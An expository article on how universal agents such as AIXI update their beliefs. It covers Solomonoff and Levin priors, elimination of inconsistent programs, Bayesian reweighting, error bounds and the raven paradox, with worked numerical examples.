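# How universal agents such as AIXI update their beliefs about the environment

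## Agents, environments and the universal prior

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings and learns to collect as much reward as it can. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 and wrote a book about it in 2005. It combines sequential decision theory with universal induction. Sequential decision theory specifies how an agent should act over many steps, provided the agent already has the right probabilities for what will happen. Universal induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, is a way to get such probabilities from data produced by an unknown process.

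The agent starts with an endless list of hypotheses, in effect every environment that a computer could simulate, and gives the simpler ones more weight. It revises its beliefs after each step, and researchers describe this revision in two ways. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes eliminating programs once they become inconsistent with what the agent has seen. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) uses Bayes' rule, which multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability of the agent's observations in that environment. Whether these are the same rule depends on what counts as a hypothesis and how much weight each one starts with.

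### The cycle of action and percept

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. Leike gives the example of a robot whose actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor or a goal-checking module supplies the reward. Rewards can be rare. In a chess game, the agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times.

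The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$. In the theory of AIXI, a percept can depend on any part of this history, even something that happened a million steps ago. Most work on reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, assumes instead that the latest observation contains everything relevant to what comes next. The theory also covers environments with traps from which no later action can free the agent.

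A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every possible history. To compare policies one needs a single number for how good the future looks, and a plain sum of rewards over an endless future may be infinite. The usual remedy is discounting: the reward at step $k$ counts with a weight $\gamma_k \geq 0$, and all these weights together have a finite sum. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is then

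$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\Big|\; h_{<t}\Big), \qquad \Gamma_t = \sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average, weighted by probability, over all futures that can arise when $\pi$ acts in $\nu$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$, the total remaining weight, keeps the value between 0 and 1 if all rewards lie in that range. The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards 459 or more steps ahead make up less than one percent of the remaining weight, so the agent in practice plans a few hundred steps ahead. Another option is a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps that all count equally. A policy is optimal in an environment if no other policy has a higher value there after any history. Such a policy exists if rewards are bounded and the agent has finitely many actions and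 possible percepts.

### Deterministic and stochastic environments

A deterministic environment is a program that reads actions and prints percepts. Given the same actions it always prints the same percepts. A stochastic environment gives a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ for each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Multiplying these probabilities over all steps so far gives the likelihood of the percepts:

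$$\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t}\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

The notation $e_{1:t}$ means the percepts from step 1 to step $t$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, so an environment assigns probabilities to percepts given the actions, but not to the actions themselves. A percept may depend on past actions but not on future ones.

Suppose an agent presses a button three times and hears a bell, a bell, and then nothing. If the button always rings the bell in an environment, the likelihood of this sequence under that environment is 0. If the bell rings with probability 0.8 on each press, the likelihood is $0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.128$. In a deterministic environment, every factor in the product is 0 or 1, so the likelihood is also 0 or 1.

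A stochastic environment is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities to any desired accuracy. Leike notes that quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable in their current form, and that there is no evidence of anything incomputable in the physical universe, so a class containing all computable environments leaves out little that an agent is likely to meet. The theory also needs a weaker notion. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that converge to it, though the estimates need not show how close they are. One example is the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually print a 1. One can run all programs side by side and add the probability of each one when it first prints a 1. The total rises toward the right answer, but the remaining error is unknown because programs that have not yet printed a 1 may still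 do so.

### The universal machine and Kolmogorov complexity

To give simpler environments more weight, the agent needs a measure of simplicity. Solomonoff chose program length, which depends on the computer that runs the program. The standard computer for this purpose is a monotone Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that reads its program from one tape and writes its output on another. It can move in only one direction along each of these two tapes, so it can never change a symbol it has printed, and its output can be checked against the history at any moment. In the version for agents, a further tape carries the actions.

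Such a machine $U$ is universal if it can imitate every other machine of this kind. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, define this using a code in which $U$ behaves like machine number $i$ when given a short label for $i$ followed by that machine's program. The label adds a fixed number of bits, however long the program is.

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then halts. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a typical record of a million coin flips has no description much shorter than itself. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The quantities $2^{-K(x)}$ then sum to at most 1 over all strings, so they can serve as weights. Switching to a different universal machine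 changes $K$ by at most a constant, the length of the prefix that makes one machine simulate the other. The constant can be large, as Leike points out, so the choice of machine may matter a good deal early on. No algorithm can compute $K$ for all strings.

### Two forms of the starting belief

Solomonoff's form of the starting belief is easiest to state first for passive prediction, without actions. Feed the universal machine with fair coin flips in place of a program, and ask how likely it is that the output begins with $x$. The chance that $\ell$ flips spell out one particular program of $\ell$ bits is $2^{-\ell}$, so the answer is a sum over programs:

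$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The star means "followed by anything or nothing". The sum covers only minimal programs, as *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* specifies. If a program prints $x$, the same program with extra bits at the end also prints $x$, and counting both would count the same coin flips twice. For an interacting agent, the machine also reads the actions, and the sum runs over programs that print $e_{1:t}$ when given $a_{1:t}$. A 20-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit program.

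A program may at some point stop printing, either because it halts or because it runs forever without producing another symbol. Suppose that programs with a total weight of 0.10 print a string $x$ of zeros and ones, that programs worth 0.06 go on to print a 1 and programs worth 0.03 a 0, and that the last 0.01 belongs to programs that never print again. Then $M(x1)$ and $M(x0)$ add up to 0.09, although $M(x)$ is 0.10. For an ordinary probability distribution the two figures would be equal. A semimeasure is an assignment that permits such a shortfall: it requires only that the whole be at least as large as the sum of its continuations. Normalisation removes the shortfall by rescaling the predictions at every step until they add up to 1. In the example the probability that the next symbol is a 1 goes from 0.6 to two thirds and that of a 0 from 0.3 to one third, and their ratio stays the same.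 (Whether the missing 0.01 stands for the end of the agent's life or for a mere gap in the predictions is a matter of dispute.)

This shortfall never disappears from $M$. For every program that keeps printing, there is a somewhat longer one that runs it for $n$ symbols and then stops. Wood and colleagues used this to prove that the share lost after $n$ symbols is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$. The programs responsible cannot be removed beforehand because, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, no algorithm can determine which programs compute proper probability distributions. Normalisation also has a drawback, since the normalised $M$ is no longer lower semicomputable, according to the classification in Leike and Hutter (2015), *On the Computability of AIXI*. It is only limit computable, which means that a program can still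 produce estimates that converge to it, but the estimates may move down as well as up.

The second form of the starting belief goes back to Leonid Levin, who published it with Alexander Zvonkin in 1970. It is a mixture, a weighted average over a whole class of environments:

$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu}\,\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}), \qquad w_{\nu} > 0, \quad \sum_{\nu} w_{\nu} \leq 1.$$

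The class contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure that respects the order of actions and percepts. Unlike the proper distributions, these can be listed by a program, since each corresponds to a monotone machine. The usual prior weight is $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of the environment's number in that list. Other positive weights are possible if they are lower semicomputable, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls that a bad choice can keep AIXI from ever learning to act well. Since no term in the mixture's sum is negative, the mixture gives the observed percepts at least $w_\nu$ times the probability that $\nu$ gives them, so no environment $\nu$ in the class can outpredict the mixture by more than the fixed factor $1/w_\nu$.

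Solomonoff's construction sums over programs, each of which either prints the observed data or does not, while Levin's sums over probability distributions, each of which assigns the data a probability. Wood and colleagues proved that the two constructions yield exactly the same set of priors.

Both forms of the universal prior compromise between two old maxims. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace one to Epicurus, who held that one should never disregard a theory consistent with the observations. The other is Occam's razor, which they interpret as advice to discard all consistent theories but the simplest. The prior keeps all consistent theories and gives more weight to the simpler ones.

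### How AIXI chooses an action

The simplest version of AIXI has a fixed lifetime of $m$ cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big(r_k+\cdots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. For one complete sequence of actions and percepts, from the first cycle to the last, the innermost sum adds up the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$ of all programs $q$ that would print exactly those percepts in response to those actions. This sum is multiplied by the bracket before it, which holds the total reward from the present cycle onward. The sum over $o_m r_m$ adds these products for all possible final percepts, and the maximum over $a_m$ picks the best final action. The same two operations repeat for each earlier cycle, back to the present. Sums and maxima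 alternate because the agent sees each percept before it chooses its next action. The "arg max" at the far left returns the action with the highest resulting value.

Past experience enters the formula only through the condition under the innermost sum. The actions and percepts of cycles 1 to $k-1$ are already fixed, so a program that would have printed different percepts in those cycles contributes nothing, whatever it predicts for the future. The formula does not divide by the total weight of the remaining programs. That total is the same for every action under consideration, so dividing by it would not change which action is best.

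Suppose AIXI is in its last cycle and can go left or right, and that only three programs exist. The first has 8 bits, but AIXI rules it out because it would have printed a different percept in cycle 3 from the one AIXI received. The second has 10 bits and gives a reward of 0.2 for going left and 0 for going right. The third has 12 bits and gives 0 for left and 1 for right. AIXI weights each program's reward by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so left scores $0.2 \times 2^{-10}$, about 0.00020, and right scores $2^{-12}$, about 0.00024. AIXI therefore goes right, although the 10-bit program has four times the weight of the 12-bit program.

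All the programs in the formula are deterministic. Hutter observes that this does not exclude noisy environments, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. AIXI can be defined as a policy that is optimal in the mixture $\xi$, and this definition also covers discounted rewards over an unlimited future.

No computer can run AIXI, because the innermost sum ranges over infinitely many programs and there is no general method for determining which will ever print a given string. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, called this the model's major drawback. Hutter later described the actions of the version with a fixed lifetime as at least limit computable, so that a program could keep improving its guess. Leike and Hutter proved that with an unlimited discounted future, the actions are not limit computable under the original definition of value. One obstacle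 is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and establishing such a tie is harder than approximating the values. An agent is limit computable if it only aims to come within a small margin of the best value and uses the definition of value given above rather than the original one.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI "can only serve as an ideal", and researchers still use it as one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighting simpler ones more heavily. Working programs must use a much smaller class of hypotheses. The best-known early example, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned noughts and crosses, a simplified form of poker and a version of Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules.

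## Discarding programs that contradict the history

When Hutter wrote in 2012 that AIXI "effectively learns by eliminating Turing machines", the machines in question were the deterministic programs in the AIXI formula. (A random environment can make a history improbable without contradicting it, so it needs a rule based on likelihood.)

### Which programs survive

To test a program $q$ before step $t$, feed it the actions $a_1\ldots a_{t-1}$ that the agent has taken, and compare its output with the percepts $e_1\ldots e_{t-1}$ that the agent has received. The program survives if its output begins with exactly those percepts. Hutter calls such a program consistent with the history. If $Q_t$ is the set of survivors, the posterior weight of a program is

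$$w_q(h_{<t}) = \frac{2^{-\ell(q)}}{\sum_{q'\in Q_t}2^{-\ell(q')}}\ \text{ if } q\in Q_t, \qquad w_q(h_{<t}) = 0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Renormalizing divides the weight of every remaining program by the same total, so a program that started with twice the weight of another still has twice the other's weight for as long as both match the history.

Discarding is permanent, because a program that output the wrong percept at step 3 will still contradict the history a thousand steps later. The agent can check a program's predictions only for the actions it has taken. Suppose two programs output the same percepts whenever the agent presses a button but different percepts when it pulls a lever. An agent that never pulls the lever can't use this difference to discard either program.

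Like AIXI itself, the rule is incomputable. If a program prints a wrong symbol, running it reveals this after finitely many steps. But if a program has stopped printing and is still running, no algorithm can always determine whether it will print again. The definition still discards a program that never prints again as soon as the history is longer than its output.

In a small example, an agent only watches a sequence of bits and has four hypotheses, whose prior weights add up to 1/2. The remaining columns give the posterior weights after each observation.

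| Output of the program | Prior weight | After 0 | After 01 | After 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000… | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0101… | 1/8 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0011… | 1/16 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0110… | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/3 | 1 |

The first bit contradicts no program, so the agent only rescales the weights. After the second bit, the agent discards 0000… and 0011…, leaving two programs with prior weights of 1/8 and 1/16. Dividing both weights by their sum, 3/16, gives 2/3 and 1/3, which keeps their original ratio of two to one.

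### How many errors a weighted vote can make

Suppose the agent must name each bit before it sees it. A natural method is a weighted majority vote: add up the weights of the survivors that predict 0, do the same for those that predict 1, and choose the bit with the larger sum. If one of the hypotheses is true, the number of errors this vote can ever make is at most

$$\log_2\frac{\text{total weight at the start}}{\text{weight of the true program}}.$$

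The bound holds because each wrong vote cuts the surviving weight (before rescaling) to half or less. The programs that predicted the wrong bit held at least half of that weight, and the agent now discards all of them. When the vote is right, the surviving weight may shrink but cannot grow, so after $E$ errors at most $2^{-E}$ of the original total is left. The true program never contradicts the history, so its own weight always remains. Its weight is therefore at most $2^{-E}$ times the original total, and solving for $E$ gives the bound. The argument also works with more than two possible symbols if the agent chooses the one with the most weight.

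If the true sequence in the example is 0110…, the programs' total weight is 1/2 and the true program has weight 1/16, so the bound is $\log_2 8 = 3$ errors. All four programs correctly predict 0 for the first bit. For the second bit, 0000… and 0011… predict 0 with a combined prior weight of 5/16, against 3/16 for a 1. The agent predicts 0, but the bit is 1, so it makes its first error and discards those two programs. For the third bit, 0101… predicts 0 with weight 1/8 and 0110… predicts 1 with weight 1/16, so the agent predicts 0 and is wrong again. After that only the true program is left, so the agent makes two errors in total.

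In other cases the vote makes as many errors as its bound allows. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* considers a class of $2^n$ sequences in which every possible string of $n$ bits occurs once as a beginning. For any deterministic predictor, some sequence in the class has the opposite of the predicted bit at each of the first $n$ steps, so the predictor makes $n$ errors. With equal weights the bound is also $n$, so no other way of voting could improve it for every class.

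Under the universal prior, the total weight is at most 1 and a program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$, so the vote makes at most $\ell$ errors if that program prints the sequence. A 20-bit program, for example, limits the vote to 20 errors, even though infinitely many programs take part and the sequence never ends. Guessing each bit at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights behind 0 and 1, gives a similar bound. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state that if the sequence has a self-delimiting description of $k$ bits, the error probabilities of this method add up to at most $k\ln 2$, about $0.69k$, plus a constant.

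All of this requires the class to contain a true program. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) presents the vote with $K$ equally weighted experts in place of programs. The vote makes at most $\log_2 K$ mistakes if one expert is perfect, but it "breaks as soon as all experts make at least one mistake", because no experts are then left to vote. The usual remedy is to reduce the weight of an expert that errs instead of discarding it. *A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (2025) uses a version in which expert $i$ starts with weight $1/(i(i+1))$ and the experts lose at least a quarter of their total weight each time the vote errs. If a wrong expert loses half its weight each time, the vote makes at most about $2.4\,(m + \log_2(1/w))$ errors, where $m$ is the number of errors the best expert makes and $w$ is its starting weight. When a perfect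 expert does exist, this bound is weaker than the one for discarding experts after a single error.

The halving argument can also fail for an agent that acts, even if a true program is in its class. Hutter examined AIXI as a predictor that names a bit, receives reward 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and looks only one step ahead. Suppose programs with 1% of the weight predict a reward for naming 0 and programs with 2% predict one for naming 1. AIXI names 1 and receives no reward. This contradicts only the 2%, because all the other programs predicted no reward for that action. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* explains that in ordinary prediction, the weights behind the two possible bits add up to the total weight, so the larger must be at least half of it. Here the weights belong to two different actions and need not add up to a fixed total.

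Each error still removes at least one program that is roughly as short as the true one or shorter. A sequence of complexity $K$ has about $2^K$ such programs, so for $K=20$ the upper bound rises from about 20 errors to about a million. Hutter suspected that this bound was far too pessimistic, since he could not construct a sequence on which AIXI makes more than some fixed multiple of $K$ errors, but he had no proof of a better one.

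### Deriving the rule from four principles

So far the rule is a definition with some good consequences. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, tried to show that an agent has to follow it. They placed four requirements on the agent's choices and made no direct assumption about its internal workings. In their setting, a hidden program prints a sequence bit by bit. The agent picks a program as its guess, and its reward depends on both programs.

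The first requirement, computability, is that each guess about the future must be a program that outputs the predicted bits. This determines which guesses the agent can consider, but it doesn't require the agent to believe that the world is a computer.

Rationality, the second demand, concerns bets on which program is the true one. For every bet, the agent must accept it, reject it or be willing to do either. It accepts a bet exactly when it would reject the same bet with gains and losses exchanged. If it accepts two bets, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of them. It accepts any bet that cannot lose and never rejects one that is sure to win. If each bet is a point in a space with one dimension per program, these conditions imply that a flat boundary separates the accepted bets from the rejected ones. This boundary is given by a list of numbers $p_j \geq 0$, one for each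 program. The agent accepts a bet that pays $r_j$ if program $j$ is true whenever $\sum_j p_j r_j$ is positive, and rejects it whenever the sum is negative. The numbers $p_j$ serve as its degrees of belief. For example, an agent that is indifferent to a bet that wins 2 if program A is true and loses 1 if program B is true has half as much belief in A as in B.

When there are infinitely many programs, the proof assumes that the stakes shrink toward zero for programs further down the list. If the agent must judge all bets with bounded stakes, its verdicts may depend on something other than the weights of individual programs, such as the average payoff far down the list. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, recover ordinary weights by also requiring the verdict on an infinite bet to match the verdicts on its finite beginnings once these are long enough.

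The starting weights follow from the principle of indifference. Initially, only a program's length and the rewards may affect the agent's choice, so it treats each further bit of code as a fair coin flip and gives a program of $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$. Sunehag and Hutter use a box of food to show how these probabilities depend on the code. If 0 stands for a carrot, 10 for an apple and 11 for an orange, the carrot gets probability 1/2 and each fruit gets 1/4. If each item has a single letter instead, all three get 1/3. Using a universal machine as the code limits the disagreement to a constant factor, but the principle does not determine which machine to use.

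The last demand, time consistency, requires the agent to discard contradicted programs. If the agent's preferred guess for the next few bits begins with the bit that then appears, the agent must keep the rest of that guess, provided that the rewards are unchanged and concern the same bits. If the agent changed the relative weights of two continuations consistent with the new bit, there would be rewards for which it preferred one continuation before the observation and the other afterwards. To rule this out for all rewards, the agent must remove the contradicted alternatives and scale up the rest by a common factor.

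Read literally, this demand is too strong. Suppose that guessing 11 wins a large prize if the truth turns out to be 00. An agent might guess 11 for that prize. Once the first bit turns out to be 1, the prize is out of reach, and the agent may sensibly change its guess for the second bit. An agent that follows the discarding rule would also change its guess, which would violate the principle. *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* includes the restriction that the argument needs. In its example, the first of two horse races is over, and the agent judges a bet on the second as if it were a bet on both races that pays nothing had the first gone differently. Rewards in worlds that the agent has ruled out then have no influence, and the remaining worlds keep their relative weights.

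Dropping any of the four principles leaves the agent's procedure only partly specified. Sunehag and Hutter note that without rationality an agent could always choose the same very short program, and that without indifference it could start from any beliefs. Without time consistency it could later change its mind about what beliefs it had started with. The same reasoning leads to AIXI if policies replace guesses and environments replace sequences. However, the assumption about shrinking stakes is harder to defend there, because it makes environments far down the list matter less.

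Of the four, time consistency is probably the easiest to reject. An agent that satisfies the other three has coherent beliefs at every moment, but its beliefs on Tuesday need not follow from those on Monday. In the example with four programs, after seeing 01 it could give 0101… a weight of 1/3 and 0110… a weight of 2/3, the reverse of what the rule prescribes. The standard objection is that someone who knows the agent plans to do this can make money from it. Beforehand, the agent would pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the sequence is 0101…, refunded if the first two bits are not 01. After seeing 01, it would sell the ticket for 0.40. It therefore loses 0.20 whenever the sequence starts with 01 and breaks even otherwise.

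This is a good reason not to plan such a reversal, but a weaker reason never to have one. An agent may come to think that its reference machine was a poor choice. If its computing power is limited, it may also think of a program at step 100 that it overlooked at the start. A bookmaker who cannot foresee the change has no sure way to profit from it. Time consistency in effect assumes that the agent chose the right prior and considered every hypothesis at the start, which is true of AIXI by construction but of hardly any other agent.

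### When a black raven counts against black ravens

Discarding can also move beliefs in an unexpected direction. A general claim such as "all ravens are black" is true in some programs and false in others, so the agent's belief in it is the share of surviving weight held by programs in which it is true. Rathmanner and Hutter showed that the universal prior can confirm such claims. If an agent instead spreads its prior belief smoothly over all possible proportions of black ravens, a proportion of exactly 100% starts with probability zero, and no observation can raise it.

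Intuitively, seeing a black raven should strengthen the belief that all ravens are black. The philosopher Jean Nicod proposed the general criterion that seeing an F that is G supports the claim that all Fs are G. Carl Hempel showed that this criterion leads to a paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green apple is a non-black non-raven, so by Nicod's criterion, seeing one supports the second claim and therefore also the claim that all ravens are black.

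Leike and Hutter (2015) found in *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* that seeing a black raven can lower an agent's belief that all ravens are black. At each step, the agent sees a black raven, a non-black raven, a black non-raven or a non-black non-raven. They constructed a universal machine whose prior gives nearly all its weight to three sequences. An endless run of non-black non-ravens has weight 1/2, an endless run of black ravens has 1/4, and a single black raven followed by non-black ravens forever has just under 1/4. All other possibilities share the small remainder. All ravens are black in the first two sequences (trivially in the first, which contains no ravens), so the initial belief is about 75%. Seeing a black raven contradicts the first sequence, which had provided most of the support for the claim. The other two sequences have about equal weight, so the belief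 falls to about 50%.

To find out when this happens in general, Leike and Hutter sorted the programs that agree with the history so far into five groups. Let $A$ be the weight of programs in which all ravens are black but which get the next observation wrong, and $B$ the weight of those that get it wrong and would later have printed a non-black raven. $C$ and $D$ are the corresponding weights for programs that get it right. $E$ belongs to programs that never print anything more. They have printed no non-black raven and never will, so they count in favour of the claim. The belief changes from

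$$\frac{A+C+E}{A+B+C+D+E} \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{C}{C+D},$$

and it falls exactly when $(A+E)\,D > B\,C$. Put differently, the belief falls if the odds in favour of the claim were better among the discarded programs than they are among the survivors. In the example $A$ is about 1/2, $C$ and $D$ are about 1/4 each, and $B$ and $E$ are close to zero.

The example used a specially built machine, but the effect occurs on every universal machine. For any computable sequence without a non-black raven, the belief that all ravens are black under the unnormalised universal prior falls at infinitely many steps, even though it approaches 1 in the long run. This happens because some programs stop printing. A program that prints the right sequence up to step $t$ and then a wrong symbol must contain a description of $t$, which makes it long if $t$ has no short description. A program that stops printing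 at step $t$ can be much shorter. Leike and Hutter describe one that, before printing each symbol, searches for a short description of the current step number. At the first number without one, it searches forever. The program only has to contain the point where it begins searching, not the number where it stops printing. At such steps $E$ is so much larger than $B$ that the agent loses more support for the claim than against it.

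Normalisation, the rescaling that removes the shortfall in the universal prior, sets $E$ to zero. The weights $A$ and $B$ then stay within a constant factor of each other, while $D$ shrinks toward zero and $C$ does not, so from some step on, every actual observation raises the belief that all ravens are black. But normalisation does not rescue Nicod's criterion. Suppose the agent has seen only green apples for a long time and is almost certain that all ravens are black. If a black raven now appeared, it would contradict the simple program behind that confidence. The remaining programs would be ones with an exception for this step, and a fair share of those later print a non-black raven, so the belief would fall. Leike and Hutter proved that such steps exist, with and without normalisation, for any computable sequence that contains no non-black ravens and keeps showing things other than black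 ravens. Their method does not settle what happens for sequences drawn at random, where whether the belief rises or falls may depend on the machine and on chance.

Leike and Hutter conclude that Nicod's criterion is at fault, and support this with an example by the statistician I. J. Good that needs no universal prior. One world has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. Another has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. A bird picked at random is about ten times as likely to be a black raven in the second world. Someone who thought the two worlds equally likely and then picked a black raven should therefore lower their belief that all ravens are black from 50% to about 9%. Without the criterion, the argument from green apples loses a premise. Other Bayesians accept the paradoxical conclusion that a green apple supports the claim that all ravens are black, but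 say it does so only very slightly, because there are so many more non-black things than ravens. Leike and Hutter object that this assumes black things are about equally common whether or not all ravens are black.

Hempel replied to Good that Nicod's criterion concerns a person with no background knowledge, while Good's example supplies a lot of it. The three-sequence example is harder to dismiss this way, because there the belief falls at the first observation. A defender of Nicod could still argue that a machine which favours those three sequences so strongly has background knowledge built in.

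## Reweighting environments by likelihood

An agent may be unsure whether a button rings a bell with probability 0.8 or 0.3. Any sequence of bells and silences is possible under both hypotheses, so the agent could never settle the question just by discarding hypotheses that its observations contradict. But a given sequence is more probable under one hypothesis than the other, and Bayes' rule increases the weight of that hypothesis relative to the other.

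### The rule

Before a percept arrives, the mixture predicts it by averaging over the environments with their current weights:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

Once the agent has received $e_t$, it updates the weight of each environment to

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)},$$

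where $h_{1:t}$ is the history including step $t$. An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. The divisor is the same for all environments and makes the new weights add up to 1. An environment that may stop producing percepts at this step has less probability to spread over the possible ones, so it tends to lose weight whenever another percept arrives.

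Suppose environment A gives a reward with probability 1/2 at every step and environment B with probability 3/4. The agent starts with equal weights on A and B, then sees a reward on each of the first two steps and none on the third.

| Percept | Mixture's probability for it | New weight of A | New weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 5/8 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Reward | 13/20 | 4/13 | 9/13 |
| No reward | 17/52 | 8/17 | 9/17 |

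The agent could also wait and update once on the whole history. If one substitutes the rule for each step into the rule for the next, the numerators multiply to the likelihood of the percepts under $\nu$. The denominators multiply to their likelihood under the mixture, because $\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ is the mixture's likelihood up to step $t$ divided by its likelihood up to step $t-1$, and everything in between cancels. The result is

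$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})}.$$

In the example, the likelihood is $1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1/2 = 8/64$ under A and $3/4 \times 3/4 \times 1/4 = 9/64$ under B. With equal prior weights, B ends up with 9/17, as in the table. Because the likelihood is a product, an agent can keep a running product for each environment and multiply in the latest probability, without going back over old percepts. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) points out that for finite classes this update takes time proportional to the number of environments.

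### How quickly evidence builds up

Three percepts hardly separate A from B. To see how many it takes, look at the odds, the weight of B divided by the weight of A. Each reward multiplies the odds by $3/2$ and each missing reward multiplies them by $1/2$. On a logarithmic scale with base 2, a reward adds 0.585 bits of evidence for B and a missing reward takes away 1 bit. If B is true, the average change per step is

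$$\tfrac34 \times 0.585 - \tfrac14 \times 1 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}.$$

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between B and A. In general it is the sum of $p\log_2(p/q)$ over all possible percepts, where $p$ is the probability of a percept in the true environment and $q$ its probability in the rival one. It is zero only if the two environments give every percept the same probability.

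Odds of 1000 to 1 correspond to about 10 bits of evidence, and the average evidence reaches that level after about 53 steps. The standard deviation at that point is about 5 bits, so individual runs can easily give odds as low as 30 to 1 or as high as 30,000 to 1. If A is true instead, evidence for A grows slightly faster, at about 0.21 bits a step, and the average reaches 10 bits after about 48 steps.

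The prior weights affect the starting odds but not the average rate at which evidence changes them. If B's complexity were 20 bits higher than A's, B would start at odds of about one to a million under the universal prior and would need about 106 steps on average to draw level with A.

### Why an action is not evidence

The update rule includes a probability for the percept but not for the action. Adding one for the action would not change the resulting weights. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) write the probability of a history as the product of two factors, one for the actions given the agent's policy and one for the percepts given the environment. The policy is the same whichever environment the agent is in, so its factor is the same for every hypothesis and cancels when the agent rescales the weights.

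Suppose environments A and B describe a machine with two levers. The first pays out with probability 1/2 in A and 3/4 in B, and the second pays out with probability 1/2 in both. Only the result of pulling the first lever changes the weights, because A and B give the second lever's result the same probability. The agent's choice of lever doesn't itself change the weights, but it affects what the agent can learn from the result.

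The agent also cannot expect to shift its beliefs in a preferred direction through its choice of actions. Before the first pull of the first lever, the mixture assigns probability 5/8 to a reward, which would raise the weight of environment B from 1/2 to 3/5. With probability 3/8 there is no reward, and the weight of B falls to 1/3. The expected weight of B after the pull is therefore $5/8 \times 3/5 + 3/8 \times 1/3 = 1/2$, the same as its current weight. This equality holds for every action and every environment whose probabilities add up to 1.

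*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) demonstrates this reweighting in a browser program. An agent walks through a maze of tiles, one of which dispenses rewards, and each hypothesis places the dispenser on a different tile. As the agent walks without receiving a reward, weight moves from the tiles it has visited to those it has not. If the dispenser gives a reward with probability 0.75, a visit without one cuts that tile's weight to a quarter relative to the unvisited tiles. The missing reward causes this change, since stepping onto the tile would not alter the weights by itself.

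All this assumes that the hypotheses describe the world outside the agent and leave its own policy out. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* drops this assumption. There a hypothesis is a whole universe $\lambda$, which includes the agent and gives probabilities to its actions as well as its percepts. The agent updates its weights twice per step, first on its own action and then on the percept. The update on the action is

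$$w(\lambda \mid h_{<t}a_t) = w(\lambda \mid h_{<t})\,\frac{\lambda(a_t \mid h_{<t})}{\rho(a_t \mid h_{<t})},$$

where $\rho$ is the mixture of all universes.

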